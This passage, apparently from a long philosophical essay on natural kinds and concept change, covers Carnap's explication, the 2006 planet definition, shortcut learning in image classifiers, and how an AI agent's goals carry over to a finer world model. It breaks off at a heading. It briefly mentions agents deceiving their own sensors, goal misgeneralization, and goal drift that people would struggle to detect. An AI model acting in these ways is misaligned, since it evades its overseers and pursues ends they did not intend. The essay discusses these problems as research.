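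LaPorte asked what would follow if the ancestry were as the biologists believed, so this reversal does not refute him. It does suggest that these biologists had already settled on a rule. Both sides argued about sequences and models, but they assumed that rodents should share an ancestor that other mammals lack. For them, whether guinea pigs were rodents was largely a factual question. LaPorte can reply that an earlier generation had stipulated the rule when it chose to classify by ancestry. A pet owner had never agreed to that rule and could have gone on calling guinea pigs rodents because of their teeth.

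### One cluster, two mechanisms

Suppose zoologists find that northern and southern tigers descend from different cats, never interbreed, and look alike only because both stalk deer in long grass, where stripes hide them. Two sets of mechanisms would then produce the cluster of properties typical of tigers.

Craver describes rules that followers of Boyd could apply here. An apparent kind should be split if different mechanisms sustain different parts of it, and two apparent kinds should be merged if one mechanism sustains both. Under these rules, the tigers should be split, since each population has its own ancestry and exchanges genes among its own members. But the same type of selection keeps both populations striped, and by that mechanism they are one kind.

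On Boyd's account, whether the tigers count as one kind depends on what we want to predict. Ancestry and interbreeding affect thousands of traits, including blood chemistry and resistance to disease, so a vet should not expect a drug that works on northern tigers to work on southern ones. But an ecologist predicting how many deer the tigers will eat may treat them as one kind. Dolphins and tuna are a real example. Their ancestry is very different, but selection for fast swimming gave them similar shapes, so a researcher has reason to group them together when studying swimming but not when studying breathing.

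The microstructural answer requires less information. Two samples of yellow metal with different atomic numbers cannot both be gold, whatever anyone wants to predict. Boyd's account gives much the same result for metals, because atomic number is the main mechanism behind nearly all their chemical properties. The tigers are harder, because the northern ones already differ genetically from each other, so someone has to decide which differences matter. A complete list of the genetic differences between the northern and southern animals would reveal their separate ancestry, but it could not show that ancestry makes an animal a tiger.

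## Fish and planets: changing a concept on purpose

A zoologist deciding whether two populations of tigers are one kind can choose the most useful classification. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that scientists often change concepts deliberately without discussing the rules they follow, and he tried to write those rules down. He called the method explication and explained it in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

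An explication replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. The first step is to make clear which concept needs replacing. Someone explicating "salt", for instance, should explain that they mean the stuff people put on food and not the family of compounds that chemists call salts. They should then propose a replacement, such as "sodium chloride", and state the rules for using it.

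Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether a replacement for a concept is correct, because the old concept is inexact. He thought we could ask only whether the replacement is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another. Putnam would disagree about "water", since he thinks the samples in our lakes had already fixed the right answer. But where a word has open texture, there is no right answer to find, so it makes sense to ask Carnap's question instead.

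### Carnap's four requirements

A good explicatum should meet four requirements:

1. *Similarity.* People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, although the two may differ considerably.
2. *Exactness.* Explicit rules govern its use and connect it to a system of other scientific concepts.
3. *Fruitfulness.* It helps scientists to state many general laws or, if it is a concept of logic, many theorems.
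4. *Simplicity.* It is as simple as the first three requirements permit.

Simplicity only breaks ties, but the other requirements can conflict, and Carnap was not consistent about which matters most. *Broadening Explication* (Österblom 2025) quotes a late remark in which Carnap called greater precision "the only essential requirement", yet many of Carnap's examples depend on fruitfulness. He noted, for instance, that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by exact tests and then dropped it because they found no laws connecting it with anything else.

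Carnap's example of temperature shows how far a new concept may depart from an old one. Suppose you enter a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. It feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer shows no change. Most people would now say that they were wrong to think the room had become warmer. Carnap concludes that "warmer" has changed its meaning, because it used to depend on how things felt. People who grew up with thermometers treat the old judgement as a mistake, just as they would if scientists had discovered what "warmer" meant all along.

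### From fish to piscis

According to Carnap, the everyday word "fish" meant roughly "animal that lives in water", and people who applied it to whales and seals were using it correctly. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life, which he calls *piscis* to avoid confusion. In his account, factual discoveries gave zoologists a reason to change a rule of language. He denies that they refuted an old belief about whales, whereas Kripke held that they did.

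Piscis meets the requirement of similarity rather poorly, since whales had been clear cases of fish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that Carnap accepted changes even to clear cases if they served another requirement. Piscis is more fruitful than the old concept because animals that meet its definition share many further properties, whereas animals that live in water have little else in common, so zoologists can make more generalizations about piscis.

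Carnap thought zoologists could instead have defined an equally exact concept that kept the whales and seals. Österblom doubts it would have been as exact, because many animals spend only part of their lives in water. Zoologists could have added a rule for such animals, but they would still have learned little from the grouping.

Carnap's definition is itself out of date. Biologists now exclude mammals from fish mainly because of their ancestry. A concept's fruitfulness depends on what scientists know and want to explain, so a later discovery can give them a reason to replace a concept they have already revised.

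### Eight planets or twelve

In 2006 astronomers publicly carried out an explication of "planet". Pluto had been the ninth planet since 1930, but it shares its region of space with many other icy bodies in the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune. The recent discovery of Eris, then provisionally named 2003 UB313, made it particularly hard to justify Pluto's status, because SpaceNews described Eris as larger than Pluto, as astronomers then believed.

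On 16 August the International Astronomical Union (IAU 2006) published a draft definition of a planet after two years of work. A planet had to orbit a star, not be a star itself, and have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape. Space Daily's *The IAU Draft Definition Of Planets And Plutons* reports that bodies above 5 × 10²⁰ kilograms and 800 kilometres across would normally qualify.

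The draft would have given the solar system twelve planets by keeping Pluto and adding the asteroid Ceres, 2003 UB313 and Pluto's moon Charon. It treated Pluto and Charon as a double planet because the pair's centre of gravity lies outside Pluto. The IAU acknowledged that the asteroids Pallas, Vesta and Hygeia would also have to count as planets if they turned out to have the right shape.

The announcement of the draft definition included the remark that "Nature decides whether or not an object is a planet." Eight days later, astronomers in Prague voted on the definition by raising yellow ballots. By then the proposal had a third condition, that a planet must have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit", meaning roughly that its gravity dominates the region. The members also voted on whether to call the remaining eight planets "classical planets".

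| Option | Status of Pluto | Planets in the Solar System |
|---|---|---|
| Draft: round and in orbit around a star | planet, and model for a new class of "plutons" | 12, with more expected |
| Final text: round, in orbit around the Sun, neighbourhood cleared | dwarf planet, which is not a planet | 8 |
| Final text with "classical" added | dwarf planet, alongside the "classical planets" | 8 classical ones, leaving room for other sorts |

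The third option resembles the islanders' choice to say that there are two sorts of velt. It won only 91 votes, and the IAU did not count the many more against it. The definition without "classical" passed by a large majority, which was also not counted. Members voted 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions, for a separate resolution that made Pluto the prototype of a new category. They then voted 186 to 183 against calling the category "plutonian objects". The IAU had already dropped the name "pluton" after complaints, especially from geologists, who use that word for a type of rock formation.

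### How the definition scores

Both definitions preserved most earlier uses of the word. The draft kept all nine planets and added at least three, while the final definition removed one and added none. The final definition also departed further from the old concept by covering only bodies that orbit the Sun, since by 2006 astronomers routinely spoke of planets around other stars.

On exactness it did worse, because the resolution did not specify how clear a neighbourhood must be. *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015) supplies a test. A body around a single star counts as able to clear its orbit if

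M / M(Earth) ≳ 0.0012 × (S / S(Sun))^(5/2) × a^(9/8),

where M is the body's mass, S is the mass of its star, and a is its average distance from the star in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. For our own Solar System, the factor for the star is 1. Putting in the known masses and distances gives these results:

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Mass needed at that distance | Mass divided by mass needed |
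|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 0.0012 | about 830 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 0.0019 | about 55 |
| Ceres | 0.00016 | 0.0038 | about 0.04 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 0.075 | about 0.03 |

Of the eight planets, Mars passes the third condition by the smallest margin, but has about 55 times the mass it needs to clear its orbit. Pluto has about a thirtieth of the mass it needs. This gap helps to explain why the condition appealed to astronomers. *Planetesimals To Brown Dwarfs* says that the clearing criterion "divides the Solar System into two distinct classes". Roundness does not separate Pluto from the larger planets.

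The criterion also makes planethood depend on where a body is. The mass needed rises with distance from the Sun, so an exact copy of Mars at the average distance of Eris would fail the test. Neither the copy's microstructure nor its surface properties would show whether it was a planet. *Planetesimals To Brown Dwarfs* concedes that a definition of this type can exclude bodies that most people would instinctively call planets.

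Whether this makes the concept more fruitful depends on who uses it. Someone who studies how planetary systems form has good reason to separate the bodies that dominate their orbits from the rest. A geologist may have more use for a class of round bodies, whose gravity is strong enough to reshape their interiors. Österblom notes that some planetary scientists opposed the definition. Both groupings are real, and we cannot use Carnap's requirements to decide which should have the old name until we say whose work the name should help.

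*A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* suggests simplifying the definition by dropping the roundness condition, since anything heavy enough to clear its orbit is probably round. It also proposes extending the definition to bodies orbiting other stars and excluding those above 13 times the mass of Jupiter, which is about the mass at which deuterium fusion begins.

Complaints have continued. *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (2025) objects that the definition leaves out planets around other stars and planets that drift freely through space, and that it does not properly explain "clearing". It also asks how anyone could know the neighbourhood of a planet hundreds of parsecs away (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). The 2015 test partly answers this last objection, because it requires only two masses and a distance. However, it shows only that a body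 could clear its orbit during its star's lifetime, not that it has, and it cannot be applied to planets without a star.

### Who can change a meaning?

Carnap wanted better concepts for science. Conceptual engineering is a broader programme in which philosophers assess and try to improve concepts of all kinds, sometimes for political reasons. The American philosopher Kevin Scharp, for example, wants to replace the concept of truth with two new concepts in theories where the old one produces paradoxes, but he is happy for people to keep saying "true" in everyday life.

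Sally Haslanger, another American philosopher, asks what we want a concept for. She says the question "What is knowledge?" can be about the concept we have, the natural kind (if any) that our words track, or the purpose of having such a concept and what would serve it best. We can ask the same three questions about jade. A mineralogist can help with the second, but a carver and a customs officer may give different answers to the third.

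In 2000 Haslanger proposed defining women, roughly, as people whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily signs of a female role in reproduction. She wanted the definition to draw attention to oppression. According to Österblom, she offered it in 2006 as an account of what "woman" already meant, in line with semantic externalism. A philosopher can therefore present the same definition as a decision about what a word should mean or as a discovery about what it already means. In *How Not to Change the Subject* (2020), Haslanger remarks that debates about whether conceptual engineering is possible are confusing because the participants start from very different accounts.

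Herman Cappelen, who denied that speakers must defer to experts, thinks externalism makes it hard to change a word's meaning deliberately. If a word's history and surroundings determine what it refers to, philosophers cannot give it a new reference just by announcing one. He says that "no individual or group has a significant degree of control" over changes in meaning. He still thinks we should say what words ought to mean, just as we can say how the world ought to be without knowing how to change it.

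The philosopher Steffen Koch replies that a linguistic community has collective control over what a word applies to in the long run, for instance by changing the descriptions people associate with it. The history of "lead" after 1913 supports him. Externalists can accept his claim, since enough new uses can change what a word refers to, as happened with "Madagascar".

A profession can change its own usage faster than a whole community can. The IAU described its resolution as a definition for "IAU usage", and astronomers who adopt it can work with the new concept regardless of how schoolteachers use the word. Österblom therefore thinks that Cappelen's problem hardly affects explication. It is more serious for Haslanger's proposal, which can achieve its political aim only if many people change how they speak.

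The philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber argue that it would be undemocratic for conceptual engineers to control which concepts everyone else uses. More than 2,500 astronomers took part in the Prague meeting, but only 411 votes, including abstentions, were recorded on Pluto's new category. Such a vote may be a reasonable way to settle a technical term, but it would be a poor way to settle a word on which other people's rights or property depend.

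### Changing the subject

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson raised the best-known objection to explication in 1963. He argued that philosophical puzzles arise from ordinary concepts, so replacing those concepts with scientific ones changes the subject instead of solving the puzzles. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

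Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many tasks but too crude for some. When a bacteriologist uses a special instrument to cut thin slices, Carnap argued, nobody accuses them of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, who defends explication, finds this reply weak because the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives.

Carnap had a better example in Zeno's paradoxes, ancient arguments that seem to show that motion is impossible. They are stated in ordinary words, but mathematicians needed an exact theory of infinite series to show where the reasoning fails. A new concept can therefore answer an old question, but not always. For example, someone who asks how the warmth we feel relates to the object itself may learn little from a thermometer.

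Strawson objected to revising ordinary concepts at all when the aim is to understand them. Later philosophers have mostly asked how much revision is too much. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) describe the worry as one about an objectionable "break" between the old topic and the new. There are several ways to respond:

- *Keep the function.* Amie Thomasson argues that we have not simply changed the subject if the new concept does the same job as the old one. Cappelen doubts that concepts have jobs. Even if they do, one word may have several. "Planet" once picked out lights that wander across the sky, and later the main bodies orbiting the Sun.
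- *Keep the topic.* Cappelen thinks people can go on discussing the same topic after a word's extension has changed. On this view, astronomers were still talking about planets in 2007. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, argues that this answers the objection if it rests on ordinary judgements about who is talking about the same thing, but that another version survives.
- *Accept the change.* Matti Eklund holds that changing the topic is sometimes exactly the point. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020), which appeared in print in 2025, likewise proposes that conceptual engineers should aim to change topics for the better, and accepts that people may end up in merely verbal disputes as a result.

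*Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (2021) finds both the appeal to function and the appeal to topic inadequate. *The Old Problem Problem* concludes that, after more than sixty years, nobody has given a fully satisfactory answer to Strawson's objection. Österblom is untroubled, because an explication may lead researchers to better questions than the ones they started with. That is a good answer for a researcher who is free to drop the old question, but it doesn't help someone who has made a promise in the old words.

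### What has to survive the change

Suppose a donor left money in 2000 to photograph every planet at close range, when spacecraft had visited every planet except Pluto. If her trustees had followed the definition the IAU adopted in 2006, the project would have been complete after the vote, without a new mission. If they had followed the draft definition, they would have had to send spacecraft to Pluto, Charon, Ceres and 2003 UB313.

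Counting the old cases that the new definition preserves does not help the trustees, because the IAU kept eight of the nine planets but dropped the only one on which they still had money to spend. Georg Brun, a philosopher who has developed Carnap's method, therefore concludes that we should judge similarity by the purposes a concept has to serve rather than by how much the old and new extensions overlap.

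The trustees need to know what the donor valued about planets. If she wanted people to see large, unfamiliar worlds, Pluto still belongs on the list, and Ceres probably does too. If she cared only about the bodies that dominate the Solar System, the work was already finished. She may never have considered which she meant, since in 2000 she had no need to. In that case the trustees have to decide how her wishes, as well as the word "planet", apply to a situation she didn't foresee, and they should start with her reasons for making the gift.

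They also need some way to refer to the old grouping. Carnap thought zoologists could use "piscis" to express most of what people had said with "fish", but often only by rephrasing the sentence, not just swapping the words. The trustees can do the same by reading the will as a gift for "the nine bodies that people called planets in 2000" and then asking whether the donor would have wanted to add any others. If they just substitute the new definition, the will no longer covers Pluto, and nothing in the revised wording will remind them to ask about it.

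## Learned classifiers: surface features or hidden causes

A machine that learns a category from examples often has only the examples, whereas the donor's trustees had a list of nine planets and could also ask about her reasons. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" to a photograph. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers collect photographs that people have labelled, and training software repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the network's outputs closer to those labels. The finished network can label every possible photograph, so it has a boundary between cows and everything else, even though nobody specified where that boundary should be.

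Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could label every example correctly by sorting either by animal or by background. The two methods would disagree about a cow in a desert, but the set contains none, and adding more cows on grass would not distinguish them. Engineers usually test the network on labelled photographs held back from training, but these come from the same source and also lack cows in deserts.

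In symbols, let L(f) be the expected error of classifier f on data from that source, and let ε be a small number. The near-optimal set contains every available classifier with

L(f) ≤ ε.

Both the animal classifier and the background classifier belong to this set, and the labelled data give no reason to prefer either. Training tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn. This is similar to the qua problem, where the plumber named lead by pointing at a lump without settling which kind the name referred to.

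### Cat shape, elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether four image classifiers of the time relied on shape or texture. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which build up their answers from small local patterns, and had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to the networks and to people. The table covers only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

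| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In ordinary photographs, cat shapes and cat fur go together, so a network can do well with either. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an animal's outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose the shape 81% of the time, although its design was the same.

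Shape is a surface property too, so people's preference for it does not show that they classify by hidden structure. Kripke expected that we would not call a reptile a "tiger" even if it had exactly a tiger's shape. The experiment did not test this, because participants only had to say what a picture showed.

Researchers now dispute the finding about networks too. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the added texture covered both the object and the background, and that people had answered by clicking icons that showed shapes. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from ordinary photographs. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

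| | Texture smoothed away | Image cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| CLIP, which learned from images with captions | 95% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training reduces this reliance. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the 2018 images are hard to recognise. Even when they limited networks to the test's own categories, the answers matched the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%, so about half did not count towards the score.

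Kayyam (2026) still argues in a position paper that the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks makes them texture-biased, and that more data will not fix this. The retrained ResNet-50 seems to be a counterexample, but its shape score may be misleading. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ordinary networks gained about as much on that score when researchers masked the background texture. The repainted photographs may therefore have taught the network to ignore texture without improving its recognition of shapes.

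### Telling a model which feature to use

A vision-language model combines an image-processing network with a language model, so a user can say in words which feature matters. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested such models on the 2018 images. When the models had to pick a label from a list, they chose the shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time. Depending on how the request was worded, the share could be as low as 49% or as high as 72%.

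Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models on seven other conflicts. In one, the name of one object is written across a picture of another. In another, the coarse pattern of one picture is combined with the fine detail of a second. These are some of the results for people and for Google's open model Gemma-4-12B:

| Feature | People, neutral question | Model, neutral question | Model, asked to use this feature |
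|---|---|---|---|
| Written word, not pictured object | 32.5% | 6.6% | 98.7% |
| Left picture, not right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 100% |
| Front picture, not back | 59.5% | 51.9% | 75.7% |
| Coarse pattern, not fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 56.5% |

A request in words can therefore settle what the examples left open, but only for some features. The researchers found that several of the features that were hard to steer with instructions were only weakly present in what the image-processing part passed to the language model. When they instead added specially trained inputs to the image-processing part, they could steer the front-or-back and coarse-or-fine choices to between 87% and 99%, while wording alone reached at most 68% on the same models.

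The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising familiar objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines. Recognising cats and chairs well therefore does not show that a model compares shapes as people do.

### The hospital in the X-ray

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not everywhere else. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34% of the images counted as showing pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did.

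They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the patients by hospital alone would have achieved an AUC of 0.861 on the first test. A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images. It could use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

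Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they raised the rate at Mount Sinai to 9.9% and lowered it at NIH to 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network had learned to rely more on which hospital an image came from, which made it look better in the usual test but perform worse elsewhere.

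Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays. A network that detects tubes could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found a similar problem in one such model, which distinguished normal from abnormal chest X-rays partly by pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

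Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) compressed the ImageNet photographs so that each category tended to have its own JPEG setting. The labels then fitted a pattern in the compression as well as in the objects shown. The more closely the setting matched the category, the more a network's recognition of objects depended on compression.

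Larger models are not reliably better at resisting shortcuts. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models on pictures of city and country cars, some with misleading backgrounds and objects, such as a pickup truck beside a traffic light on a city street. They scored each model by its lowest accuracy on any combination of car, background and object. This score barely correlated with model size (0.05) but correlated moderately with the amount of training data (0.41). Among models trained on about two billion images, those trained on a carefully filtered set averaged 78.7%, while those trained on an unfiltered set averaged 54.1%.

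### Two predictors and a question

Instead of hoping that training picks the intended feature, engineers can keep several hypotheses and ask a person to choose. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. *Diversify.* A network has two or more output units, called heads, that share most of the calculation. Each head must fit the labelled data. The heads must also give different answers on unlabelled data that contain new combinations, such as cows in deserts.
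2. *Disambiguate.* The program finds the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label a few, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

With f₁ and f₂ as the heads, training minimises roughly

error(f₁) + error(f₂) + λ · I(f₁, f₂),

where λ sets how much diversity counts. I is the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the first would be using the same feature. An optional further term stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

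In one test, the labelled photographs showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. DivDis, with two heads and 16 answers from a labeller, reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Two networks trained separately in the usual way reached 34.8%, and choosing between them with the same kind of query raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same thing. DivDis did less well on a test of hair colour in celebrity photographs, where it scored 55.0% and a rival method reached 81.1% after tuning on labels for the hardest group.

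Stuart Armstrong works on a related problem he calls concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes how the concepts behind a goal can break down, as physicists' concept of the ether did, and people must then extend old results into a new framework. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* presents a small test. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" written on them and other faces always have "SAD", while the unlabelled images contain all four combinations. A program should find one classifier for the expression and another for the text, then ask a person which was meant.

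Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, also tried its method on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Earlier programs had learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Silicon Canals' *Aligned AI's breakthrough enables AI systems to “think” in human-like concepts*, a reprinted company release, says that the new program detected the change. This is weaker evidence than the bird results because the company is describing its own product.

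These methods need unlabelled data in which some examples have one feature without the other, and inputs that carry information about both. Adding heads would not separate H2O from XYZ in photographs of a glass, because the two liquids look the same. The methods also assume that the person asked knows the answer. A radiologist can say whether "pneumonia" meant the disease or the hospital. But if a program trained on nephrite had asked a Chinese carver in 1750 whether the new Burmese stone was *yù*, the carver might have had to decide, and another carver might have decided differently.

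### Samples without an aim

A classifier's labelled examples resemble the samples in a baptism, and its examples of other categories resemble the foils in Stanford and Kitcher's account of "gold". But the namer at a baptism aims to name a kind, and training doesn't give a classifier that aim. Training rewards the network for matching labels, so the network can use any feature that helps it match them.

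The difference matters when someone discovers hidden structure. Putnam thought Archimedes would have stopped calling a piece of metal "gold" once he understood its structure. A network that has learned to call yellow metal "gold" will keep doing so until someone changes its training data, whatever chemists discover. A vision-language model is in between because it may change its answer when a user tells it about the chemistry.

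The people who supply the labels do have aims, which is why we can call the X-ray network mistaken. Its label "pneumonia" came from radiologists' reports, where the word refers to a disease. If the label meant whatever the network applied it to, the network could never be wrong. We therefore have to distinguish what a label refers to from what makes a machine apply it.

### Whether a language model's words refer

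A language model that learns only from text has never encountered a tree. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that this looks like a reason to deny that its word "elm" refers to elms. They answer that people wrote the text, and that those people's use of "elm" goes back through other speakers to the trees. That link may be enough for the model's word to refer, as it was for Putnam's. By contrast, if the wind blew the letters "elm" into the sand, they would refer to nothing, because no speaker's use of the word had helped to produce them.

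We can adapt Twin Earth to this argument. Suppose writers on both planets in 1750 had produced the same texts, and someone trained a language model on each set in the same way. The two models would be identical, and since neither contains water, the objection about Oscar's body does not arise. If Putnam is right about the writers and Mandelkern and Linzen are right about the models, one model's word "water" refers to H2O and the other's to XYZ.

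The main objection concerns intention, which Kripke required of each new speaker in the chain. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions, and that deference to human speakers cannot replace them. A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that training partly serves the same purpose as intention, because it corrects the model whenever its predictions depart from what people wrote. A model can also follow a change of use. If a user mentions a pet aardvark called Napoleon, the model will use the name for the aardvark in that conversation and for the emperor in the next. Whether this is enough depends on whether reference requires an intention or only a reliable way of continuing other people's use. Human speakers do not settle the question,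 because they normally have both.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), which predates Mandelkern and Linzen's paper, looks for meaning instead in how a model's internal states relate to each other. On that view, a model could capture much of what "water" means even if the word referred to nothing. But the twin models have the same internal relations, so those relations alone cannot make "water" refer to H2O in one model and XYZ in the other.

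If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, whatever a model's sources leave unsettled about a word's meaning is also unsettled in the model's use of the word. For example, gem laboratories disagree about whether a rock made mostly of omphacite is jadeite, and no further fact would settle what "jadeite" covers when a model that learned the word from their reports uses it.

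## An agent that values jade or diamonds: extending a goal to a finer world model

A language model asked about jadeite can report that the laboratories disagree, but a machine instructed to gather jade has to take the stone or leave it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal is stated in one world model (an "ontology" in computer science), and when the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the extreme case, in which the better model does not contain the objects we value at all.

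### A map from new states to old ones

Let O₀ be the set of states in the old, coarse model, and let U be a utility function, which gives each of those states a number for how good it is. Let O₁ be the set of states in the finer model. U assigns no numbers to states in O₁, so the agent needs a map φ that takes each fine state to a coarse one. It can then value a fine state s at

U(φ(s)).

Hibbard (2011) meets a similar problem in *Model-based Utility Functions* while trying to stop agents from deceiving their own sensors. An agent that values its own inputs may do this, so he wants utility to depend on the agent's model of its environment instead. But the agent has to learn that model, so its designers can only write specifications that the agent later matches to the structures it has learned.

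The categories in an old world model are sometimes easy to match with those in a finer one. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, points out that we can describe water as a collection of molecules or, in more detail, as a collection of hydrogen and oxygen atoms. If a law connects each old category with a new one, the agent can use that law to translate its goal. Pärnpuu distinguishes these cases from harder ones, such as when one old category corresponds to several new ones.

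Suppose the machine has gathered only nephrite, and now learns that a green stone may also be jadeite, omphacite or kosmochlor. Any map that counts nephrite as jade fits its experience. If each new subtype is either in or out, there are 2³ = 8 such maps, from "nephrite only" to "all four". For k new subtypes there are 2ᵏ, which is over a million for twenty. If a subtype can count as partly jade, there are infinitely many. These maps agree on every past case but differ on new ones, as image classifiers that have seen cows only on grass can.

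Each yes-or-no answer about a subtype halves the number of maps, so k answers would be enough. But the machine might then learn to grow green stones in a laboratory, producing subtypes that nobody had thought to ask about. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit situations that the system itself creates.

The islanders who traded velt have a different problem, because their old stock contained both minerals. If they map both to "velt", they reproduce every past price, but those prices may have been wrong for one of the minerals.

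### Making the two models behave alike

De Blanc chooses the map that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. His models have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, contains the probability of each observation in each state.

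The map φ is stochastic, which means that it can send one fine state to several coarse states with different probabilities. A second map, here called ψ, goes from the old model to the new. To test a pair of maps for some action:

1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what the action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back with ψ.
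4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

The maps should also pass the same test in the other direction, and both models should predict similar observations. De Blanc therefore looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation to the first.

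De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. A computer search started ten times from random maps between the old squares and the new. Its best result matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still values only the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might instead aim one square short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it had thought.

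If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the same map would have given the new middle square about half the value. This value comes from how the squares connect, so it isn't evidence that anyone cares half as much about the middle square.

The method can also fail to give a unique answer. Suppose an agent walks round a ring of four squares that look the same, and values one of them. Rotating the map by one square changes which square the agent values but not the score, so the score gives no basis for choosing between rotations. Even in the corridor, the search found several different maps that no small change would improve. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models.

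If nephrite and jadeite produce the same observations and respond to the agent's actions in the same way, the best map sends both to "jade". The agent would treat XYZ as water for the same reason. This basis for classifying them is questionable because matching behaviour means following surface properties, as far as the agent's sensors can detect them, and someone who cares about composition would want a different map.

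A slightly wrong mapping of a goal onto a new world model may be more dangerous than a badly wrong one. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by Stuart Armstrong, who rated the danger as low if a crisis scrambles an agent's utility so badly that the agent cannot affect that utility. Armstrong rated the danger highest if the crisis adds a lot of noise, because people would find the change difficult to detect.

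### Diamonds made of carbon-13

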